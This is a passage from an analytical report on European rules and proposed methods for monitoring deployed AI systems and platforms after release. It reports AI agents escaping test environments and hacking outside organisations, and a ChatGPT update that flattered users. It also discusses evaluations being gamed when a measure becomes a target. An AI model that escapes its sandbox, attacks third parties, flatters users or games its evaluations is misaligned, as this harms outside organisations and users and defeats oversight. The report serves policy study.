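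Hospitals and medical registries also hold the data that could show a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues used data from Norway's national endoscopy registry, which already collects detection rates for individual doctors. If such a registry also recorded whether the AI was on during each examination, researchers could track performance with and without AI for years and across software updates.

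## European rules on assessing and monitoring systems in use

The American plans for updating medical devices cover the device but little about the people around it. Two European laws are broader. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest online platforms to assess each year how their services could harm elections, public health or fundamental rights. The AI Act (2024) contains rules on feedback loops, planned updates and monitoring after sale, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the central ones until December 2027 or later.

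### A yearly cycle for very large platforms

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, as the law is formally called, requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that come from a service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. The law doesn't define the term. Instead it lists four areas:

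- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- public health, the protection of children, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental well-being

A company must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it has found, for example by testing and changing the recommender. Under Article 37, an independent auditor paid by the company checks every year whether the company has met its duties. Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit, the assessment and the measures it took within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gets the full versions and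 can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

If the law had existed in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its new ranking before launch. The assessment might still have missed the main problem, since the company's tests on readers couldn't show how political parties would respond. The requirement to repeat the assessment every year would have mattered more, because Facebook's researchers reported the parties' complaints in April 2019 and the next assessment would have had to deal with them. The Commission could also have demanded the supporting documents, which companies must keep for three years. In reality, outsiders learned of the complaints from a leak in 2021.

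### What the first assessments contained

The first 19 services had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023, and the public versions appeared about 15 months later, in November 2024. A feed retrained every week would have changed about 65 times in that period.

The companies typically divided the law's broad areas into specific risks and rated how severe and how likely each would be without safeguards. They then listed their safeguards and rated the risk that remained. For example, a company might rate election misinformation as a high risk, describe its fact-checking and labels, and conclude that the remaining risk is moderate. A reader can check that conclusion only with data on how many people still saw false claims and how many would have seen them without the labels.

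Such data were mostly missing. Civil society groups that reviewed the reports in March 2025 complained that the companies gave little evidence that their safeguards worked and little detail about whom they had consulted. The groups also found that the companies wrote mainly about what users post and much less about risks from the design of the service, including its recommender. This gap is serious because the effects in the Facebook case came from the weights in a ranking formula, not from rules about forbidden posts.

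### Data for researchers

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps if they had the companies' data. Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, gives them two ways to get it. The simpler one covers data that anyone can see on the site, such as public posts and their view counts. Qualified researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request this data directly from the company.

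The other route covers internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and explain how the data will be kept safe. If the coordinator in the company's home country approves, it sends the company a request with a deadline. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. The researcher may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must publish the results free of charge.

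This second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules for it took effect. Those rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests on new features. Researchers could therefore ask for the results of the kind of test that Facebook ran before its 2018 change. But they can't make a company run a new experiment, such as changing the feed for whole cities, because Article 40 gives access only to existing data.

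Even the simpler route has led to disputes. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, and that the data researchers got was often partial or unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues had studied X's feed without the company's help. X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect even public posts automatically, and the first fine under the law was partly for this ban.

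### What enforcement has covered

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. It found that X sold blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. All three are breaches of transparency or design rules that an official can establish by inspecting the site and its terms, without having to prove that X's algorithm changed anyone's politics. The Commission has examined X's recommender system in a separate investigation, which it extended in January 2026 to cover X's switch to a system based on the language model Grok.

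The duty to assess new functions in advance produced a faster result. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and liking posts. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. It could ask for the assessment that TikTok should already have made, without having to show that anyone had become addicted. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently from the EU.

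Regulators take longer to deal with gradual harm from an established service. TikTok had offered endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations for years before the Commission provisionally found, in February 2026, that the company had not properly assessed how these features affect users' well-being.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

The AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that develop a system and sell it or put it into service (providers), and some on the organisations that use it (deployers). The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

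Article 15 is the provision of European law closest to the theory of performative prediction. It covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop that remains.

Suppose a careers site recommends engineering jobs, and men and women are equally interested and click on 5% of the adverts they see. Because of old data, the site shows 60,000 of its first 100,000 adverts to men. It records 3,000 clicks from men and 2,000 from women. A model trained on the number of clicks will estimate that men make up 60% of interested users, and the site will keep showing them 60% of the adverts. The provider could weaken this feedback loop by counting clicks per advert shown, which gives 5% for both groups. It could also show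 a small share of adverts at random to collect data on people the model would not select.

Article 15's definition of a feedback loop is narrower than the one researchers use, because it covers only "possibly biased outputs". It also doesn't define what counts as continuing to learn. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that engineers retrain by hand every month could have the same loop, but its provider might argue that the rule doesn't apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

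The high-risk list does not include ordinary news and video feeds, which is the larger gap. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large platforms, but the final law left them out. The rule on feedback loops therefore does not cover the systems whose feedback loops are best documented, and only the more general duties of the Digital Services Act apply to them.

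### Planned changes, rights and monitoring

A provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The American plans for medical devices work similarly, but the regulator reviews them. In Europe, for most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself and needs no outside approval.

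Article 27 applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy high-risk AI systems, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, they must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must cover how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise it and what they will do if harm occurs. They must notify the authorities of the result and update the assessment if any of this changes, but unlike large platforms they have no yearly deadline. A private employer that ranks job applicants with AI doesn't have to do any of this, although its decisions can matter as much to people as a public agency's.

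After release, the provider must track the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 72, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data", some of which may come from deployers, to check that the system still complies with the Act. The maker of a polyp detector would therefore track how well the detector finds polyps, but would have no clear duty to track how well doctors find them without it.

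Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as events or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident as soon as they have established a likely causal link to their system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states.

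The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The article doesn't mention automatic retraining, which could overwrite the version involved in the incident before the investigation ends. A provider would have to save a copy of each version to reconstruct what happened.

### Which duties apply now

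The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable a few days before the high-risk rules were due to take effect. Its two main stated reasons were delays in the technical standards for how companies can comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
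|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, mitigation, audit and data access (Digital Services Act) | Very large platforms and search engines | In force; access to internal data since October 2025 |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | From 2 December 2027 |
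| Conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports (Articles 43, 72 and 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but without practical effect yet |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

As for the fourth row, the regulation didn't postpone Articles 43, 72 and 73, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The Commission no longer has to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance that includes a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

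Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining an adaptive system counts as such a change. If retraining changes billions of parameters but not the model's structure or purpose, a provider could argue that the design is the same, and the system could stay exempt for years while its behaviour changes.

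One of the new provisions already applies. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It does not require them to look for biased feedback loops in this way.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes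 draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

Unlike in the Digital Services Act, "systemic risk" here means large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 requires developers who sign it to always assess four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation could cover some of what happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A gradual fall in the hiring of young workers fits much less well, and a developer couldn't measure it from its own records.

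Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first use of these powers in October. It concerned AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models had breached the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations.

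The Commission has so far only asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, which lawyers doubt the Act covers. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act will place few requirements on a model until its developer releases it.

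### One update under both laws

To see how the rules fit together, suppose the careers site has 50 million monthly users in the EU and first released its recommender in January 2028. Targeted job adverts are on the high-risk list, so both laws apply. The documents for the first assessment describe weekly retraining on users' clicks. In March 2028 the site's operator wants the recommender to learn from employers' replies too, so that it shows people jobs where they are likely to get a reply.

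| When | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | The site | Decide whether the change could have a critical impact on systemic risks and, if so, assess it first |
| Before the update | The site | Repeat its AI Act assessment if the change is substantial, since the original plan covered only clicks, and take measures against feedback loops |
| Before first using the recommender | A public job centre | Assess the effects on jobseekers' fundamental rights |
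| From March 2028 | The site | Monitor the recommender's performance |
| 1 June | The site | Discover that equally qualified women see fewer engineering jobs, because some employers reply to them less often |
| By 16 June | The site | Report a serious incident if this breaches discrimination law; by 3 June if it is a widespread infringement |
| August 2028 | The site | Complete its yearly assessment under the Digital Services Act |
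| By November 2029 | The site | Publish that assessment, if it takes as long as the first round did |

The report in June goes to the AI Office, which has supervised AI systems built into very large platforms since the 2026 amendment. The amendment's preamble makes the assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining such systems. According to the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one of the laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials who read the incident report may therefore be unable to use it in a case about systemic risks.

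The June deadline also depends on what the site monitors. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and nobody will notice a slow divergence between two groups without comparing them. If the site monitors only how many users click and how many employers reply, both numbers may rise while women see fewer and fewer engineering jobs, and the 15 days will not start.

### Self-assessment, vague terms and slow harm

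Critics object that under both laws companies largely judge themselves. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, questions whether several of these procedures suit AI and argues that the Act's reliance on older product laws leads it to neglect risks specific to AI. Defenders can reply that a company knows its own system best, that platforms undergo audits, and that Article 43 lets the Commission require outside assessment for more kinds of system later. The Facebook and ChatGPT cases support part of this reply, because employees at both companies noticed the problem themselves, but managers decided against acting or acted late. Requiring the companies to record what they knew in documents a regulator could demand might have helped even without an outside assessor, though such a requirement would help less where nobody in a company has looked for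 problems.

The vagueness of "systemic risk" is harder to defend. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the law's list of topics broad and ambiguous, and says it could cover a huge range of policy issues. A broad list can cover effects that legislators didn't foresee. A precise list drawn up in 2017 would probably not have included the number of points that a feed awards for a comment. But without agreed measures, two platforms can rate the same risk differently, and an auditor has no basis for saying which is right. Some of the vagueness reflects the state of research. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating the misuse of general-purpose AI as immature, and report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

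Incident reporting has a different weakness because it starts from an event. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". That can work if the pattern consists of incidents. For example, ten reports of hiring software that rejects disabled applicants may reveal a common fault that no single provider could see. But no single event would prompt a report if doctors slowly became worse at finding growths without AI, or if a newspaper's readers gradually moved to angrier sources.

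American state laws on the most advanced models have the same limitation. According to The Paypers (2026), since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to gradual changes in jobs, skills or public debate.

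## Proposals for feeding what monitoring finds back into design

Incident reports can miss gradual effects, so researchers have proposed other ways to notice them and to pass the findings to people who can change the system. These include a design document that the company keeps updating, a channel for public reports, an index of chatbot use, and government statistics that link use to harm.

### What developers and outsiders evaluate now

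*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It checked them for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

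Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released three years later. Outsiders can't make up for this, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used, and some data centre operators won't even disclose their zip code. Working conditions appeared in 8% of developers' reports, and outsiders hardly covered them either. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business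 metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The survey deliberately leaves out effects on employment, trust and inequality, which depend on how people use a model. The four proposals would help to track these effects.

### Reward Reports

The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of feedback also proposed Reward Reports. Later the same year, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a template. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, what its designers expect to happen, what they will measure and what would make them reconsider. A model card, which developers usually publish with a model, describes the model at one moment, whereas a Reward Report also has a changelog where the designers note each change, the reason for it and what they have learned.

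The template separates performance metrics, which the system is trained to raise or its designers use to tune it, from oversight metrics, which people only watch. Designers must explain why they left the oversight metrics out of the reward. A short report for an invented podcast app might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Podcast recommender, in use since January. Contact: the recommendations team. |
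| Optimisation intent | Raise minutes listened, as a stand-in for shows that people value. Oversight metrics: the median length of new episodes, and a monthly survey that has too few answers to train on. Known risk: long episodes earn more minutes even if they are dull. |
| Institutional interface | Hosts depend on recommendations for income. They can ask for a review of how the app ranks their show. |
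| Implementation | A neural network, retrained every Sunday on the last eight weeks of listening. |
| Evaluation | A two-week A/B test raised listening by 4%. It could not show how hosts would respond. |
| Maintenance | Review every three months, or sooner if the median episode length changes by more than 10% or the hosts' association asks. |

Suppose that by March the median length of new episodes has risen 12%, from 42 minutes to 47, which triggers a review. The team finds that hosts are padding their interviews, so it changes the reward to the share of each episode that listeners finish. It writes in the changelog that it expects the median to return to about 42 minutes. By June the median is down to 25 minutes, because hosts have begun to cut interviews into parts. The forecast was wrong, but because the team wrote it down, it can see which assumption failed. To show that the reward caused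 the change, the team would still need a comparison, such as the episode lengths of hosts who get most of their listeners elsewhere.

Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through conversations with the public. Users could flag a reply as biased, inappropriate or out of context. Meta planned to use these flags in later updates and to release performance data so that other researchers could find ways to make such systems safer. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers to turn the existing documents into a Reward Report. This raised questions that a model card does not cover: how often Meta would retrain the model, who could veto its public operation, and what outputs would make the designers take it offline. OpenAI faced the last of these questions in April 2025, when it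 released an update that flattered users. It had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

The examples show that people can fill in the template, but not whether doing so improves designers' decisions. The company writes the report itself, and can choose loose triggers or ignore them. The white paper therefore envisioned outside auditors checking the reports, people challenging design choices in court, and trade regulators and standards agencies using the reports. Hosts who learn from a published report that a 10% change triggers a review can avoid one by lengthening their episodes by 9%.

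### Individual reports that add up to evidence

The designers of the podcast app tracked episode length because they had thought of padding, but people who live with a system may notice effects its designers did not think of. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel through which anyone affected by a given system can report a bad experience. The channel's operator combines the reports over time and acts when they show a systemic problem. The operator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outsider such as a charity or government agency.

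Two American reporting systems show why combining the reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to banks, which must answer each one, but Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that has resulted from patterns in the complaints. Analysts monitor VAERS, which collects reports of possible side effects after vaccination, for effects that are reported unusually often. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Analysis of the VAERS reports later showed that the added risk was mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

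They see the withdrawal of ChatGPT's flattering update as an accidental version of the same process, in which likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many users shared a complaint. But the flattery made for funny screenshots, and a fault that affects few people or is dull to read about would not spread that way.

The operator has to decide when reports suggest more than bad luck. Suppose a charity collects complaints about a bank's lending software, and a quarter of the bank's applicants belong to an ethnic minority. If the software treats everyone alike and everyone is equally likely to complain, a quarter of the complaints will come from the minority. The charity allows for minority applicants being up to twice as likely to complain. Even fair software could then produce 50 complaints from them for every 75 from the others, or 40% of the total.

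The charity compares this 40% with an unfair case in which the minority makes 60% of the complaints. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each complaint from the minority multiplies the score by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each complaint from anyone else divides it by 1.5. The charity raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, which happens once the minority's complaints outnumber the rest by eight. If the minority's share is really 60%, this takes 40 complaints on average. If the software is fair and the assumption about readiness holds, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the charity keeps watching. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new complaint, will eventually give a false alarm by chance.

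At 60%, minority applicants complain 4.5 times as often as others. If they are twice as likely to report a problem when they have one, they still have problems 2.25 times as often. But if they are 4.5 times as likely to report one, the software could be fair. The charity can't tell which is true from the complaints alone, so it would have to contact a random sample of applicants, including those who never complained. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier method for detecting unfairness that also tests reports as they arrive and assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ.

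Complaints can also mislead if people organise a campaign against a company, and many people who are harmed never report it. Some can't know they were harmed. For example, a woman can't tell from her own use of a careers site that it shows men engineering jobs it never shows her.

Even good evidence may not lead to change. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. The FairFare project had more success. It combined ride-hailing drivers' pay records, which helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

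### Who counts as the public

Anyone who runs such a channel must decide whose reports to invite. In *Who is the public?*, an essay on a workshop she ran in Berkeley, Dai (2026) argues that this choice affects which concerns come up.

The simplest source of information is the system's users. Dai and other researchers analysed posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. Someone following the forum could have noticed this almost immediately, about a year before OpenAI described the popularity of deeply personal advice as one of its biggest lessons. But the posts don't show how common such use was, because people who post on a forum about ChatGPT aren't typical users.

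Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them specific questions, which gives them more control but takes the conversation out of its natural setting. Dai says that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who takes part. Opinion polls can reach people who don't use AI, but she trusts them only for coarse judgements. In one poll presented at the workshop, AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while Americans overall were generally negative.

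Some of the people most affected may never use the system. People who live near a new data centre have a stake in AI whether or not they use a chatbot, as do freelance translators whose clients have switched to one. Relatives may also notice harm before the user does. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that a chatbot has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". A form that accepts complaints only from users would exclude such reports.

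### An index of what people ask chatbots

Outsiders can investigate a chatbot without waiting for complaints by asking it questions and checking the answers. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, argues that such audits give limited insight into risks to society unless the auditors know how often people ask the same things. The number of harmful answers depends on both:

harmful answers = times people ask × share of answers that are harmful

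Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer half the time when someone asks about an obscure conspiracy theory, but only 1% of the time when someone asks how to vote. If people ask about the theory 200 times a month and about voting 2 million times, the chatbot gives 100 harmful answers a month about the theory and 20,000 about voting, though an auditor comparing only these rates would naturally worry more about the theory.

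Marsh ran into this problem while studying chatbots with the research group AlgorithmWatch during Germany's 2024 state elections. The team didn't know whether its test questions resembled those of real voters, so it asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in prompts. The EU's legal route to internal data was not yet open, so the team relied on the companies' goodwill. Microsoft supplied some figures, which showed 2,000 to 4,000 election-related prompts per state in August and more than 6,000 in September. For the 2025 federal election, they showed that many more prompts mentioned the far-right party AfD than other parties. But the figures covered only specific keywords, mostly by month, so the team couldn't see what people wanted to know.

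His model for a better source is Google Trends, a free service that shows how interest in a search term changes. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Trends*, describes how it measures searches for a term relative to all searches in the same place and period, and sets the highest point to 100. A similar index for chatbots could be

index = 100 × topic's share of prompts this month / its highest monthly share

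If 3,000 of 10 million prompts in August concern an election, and 6,000 of 12 million in September, the shares are 0.03% and 0.05%, and the index rises from 60 to 100. The number of election prompts doubles, but the index rises by only two thirds because total chatbot use also grows.

An index built this way would help auditors choose realistic questions and notice sudden changes. It would not be enough for the calculation Marsh wants because, like Google Trends, it would publish no volumes. A topic with 200 prompts at its peak and one with 2 million would both reach 100 on their own charts. The operator would also have to publish at least rough counts, such as "between 1 and 3 million". Chatbot prompts are longer and more varied than searches, so software would have to group them by meaning, as Anthropic's Clio does. A different grouping could produce a different trend.

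Companies publish some usage data, including monthly figures from OpenAI, but Marsh objects that they choose what the data cover and focus on the use of AI for work. Anka Reuel, who led the survey of social impact evaluations, has a similar complaint in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." She co-leads the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real conversations from outside the companies. Researchers can use such collections to check some of the companies' claims, but Marsh considers outside datasets far too small and unrepresentative to replace the companies' own records.

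### Government statistics that link use and harm

Governments can require data that researchers can only request. Stein and colleagues recommend linking records of use with records of harm, and they also list data that governments could start collecting. The table gives some of their suggestions.

| Data | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use by industry and region | Find industries that rely heavily on AI, or compare regions' economies | Competitors could spot gaps in the market |
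| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applicants | Decide which uses need attention first | The same |
| Chat logs from users who consent | Study sycophancy and over-reliance | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may be untypical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse |
| Minutes when a model was unavailable | Prevent harm from outages as reliance grows | Companies already have reasons to avoid outages |

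The benefit comes from combining incident counts with data on use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that counts of AI incidents mean little without knowing how much the systems are used. Suppose that hospitals report 300 wrong doses in AI-written notes one year and 450 the next, while the number of notes triples. The rate of wrong doses per note has halved, even though the count has risen.

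Usage data can also show where to look for the cause of errors. If one version of the software wrote a tenth of the notes but made 180 of the 450 errors, its error rate is six times that of the other versions. A health regulator could ask the developer to withdraw or repair that version, then check whether errors fall. Hospitals may have used that version for harder cases, so a fall after the repair would be better evidence that it was at fault than the initial difference. Stein and colleagues stress this follow-up because incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective measures. Transport safety boards, which investigate accidents, have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

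Records of outages might even help with the counterfactual. If a model fails for an afternoon, researchers could compare how work goes in offices that depend on it and in offices that don't. This would show how much people rely on the model when it suddenly fails, but not how the same offices would have worked if they had never adopted it.

Britain's Office for National Statistics offers precedents for collecting the data. It already receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with a few useful requests and refine them. Voluntary arrangements are quicker, but the companies with the most to hide may be the least willing to join. Compulsion would also miss some use, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company records it.

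### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

More detailed records about a person are more useful for finding causes but more dangerous if they leak. An index of election topics needs only totals, but a study of whether chatbot users lose their jobs has to match individual records. Criminals can also learn from detailed incident reports which attacks work.

Trade secrets are a harder problem for Reward Reports than for a government office that collects figures on industries. The office can keep its figures confidential, but a Reward Report loses most of its purpose if it hides the reward. Stein and colleagues argue that publishing some information could increase competition by showing newcomers where demand is. They also warn that full confidentiality has elsewhere led to conflicts between companies' interests and public safety.

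Analysing the data has become cheap, as Clio's running costs show, but someone still has to negotiate access, check reports and follow them up for years. Company-funded monitoring can be of poor quality. Independent projects often depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out, as happened to UberCheats, a browser extension for checking delivery workers' pay. A levy on large developers, collected by a public body, would make companies fund monitoring without letting them choose who does it, but they would probably resist paying for their own critics.

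### Measures that become targets

Better access does not help if companies learn to improve the figures instead of their systems. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 1,000 cases of misuse a month, and one detects 900 while the other detects 300. If a regulator publishes the number of cases detected, the less careful company looks three times as safe. The regulator could plant test cases and publish the share each company catches, but the companies would then have reason to train their detectors on whatever the planted cases have in common.

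Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare this with schools that teach to the test and programmers who write needlessly long code because their employer counts lines. They think the trap is worse in AI because a model can adapt to its evaluation without anyone having to understand the test. That claim is too strong for models whose parameters stay fixed during a test, since a developer still decides what to train the next version on. The claim does fit the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI judged partly by the ratings it had trained the model to get.

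Gasser and colleagues conclude that oversight should work through learning and inquiry rather than measurement alone. Esmer and Ozel (2026) put more emphasis on measurement in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, calling for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. The Facebook case supports both positions, because interviews with political parties revealed an effect that the company's main measures did not show, but outsiders needed data to check what the parties had said.
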